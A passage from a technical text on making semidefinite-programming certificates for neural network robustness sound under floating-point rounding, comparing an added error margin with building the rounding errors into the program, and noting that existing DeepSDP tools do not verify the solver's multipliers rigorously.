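where uᵢ is an upper limit on the computed activation and τ_out covers rounding in the output layer. Each coupled pair adds at most λᵢⱼ|zᵢ − zⱼ|(τᵢ + τⱼ). The limits uᵢ have to hold for the computed values, so interval arithmetic must widen each pre-activation range by τᵢ before it continues to the next layer.

For the six-neuron network in the 32-bit format, the total margin is about 0.000002, and the computed output stays below 2.1215. In the example with 2²⁴, τ is about 2, so the margin correctly prevents the certificate from proving x − f(x) ≤ 0.1.

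The margin can be much larger in shorter formats. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a bias, the factor nu is about 0.00005 with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers that have a relative error of 2⁻¹¹, nu is about 0.38 if the additions also use that format, which makes the margin too large to be useful for most purposes. Large multipliers also increase the margin, so a certificate that is nearly optimal in exact arithmetic may not give the best bound for the deployed network.

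A second option is to include the errors in the program from the start. Each eᵢ becomes an additional input between −τᵢ and τᵢ, with the constraint (τᵢ − eᵢ)(τᵢ + eᵢ) ≥ 0 and its own multiplier. The soundness proof stays the same, and the solver can choose multipliers that suit the rounded network. But the matrix gains one row for every hidden neuron, so for large networks, correcting for the errors afterwards takes far less computation. Semidefinite programming can also bound rounding errors directly, as Magron, Constantinides and Donaldson do for numerical programs in *Certified roundoff error bounds using semidefinite programming*. Tighter values of τᵢ would reduce the margin in either approach.

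No published DeepSDP tool appears to verify the solver's multipliers rigorously or to allow for rounding in the deployed network. Dathathri and colleagues come closest to rigorous verification by using a full eigenvalue decomposition for the final bound. This removes the solver's tolerance as a source of error, but the decomposition is itself a floating-point calculation, so the bound would still need a margin like Rump's to count as a proof.
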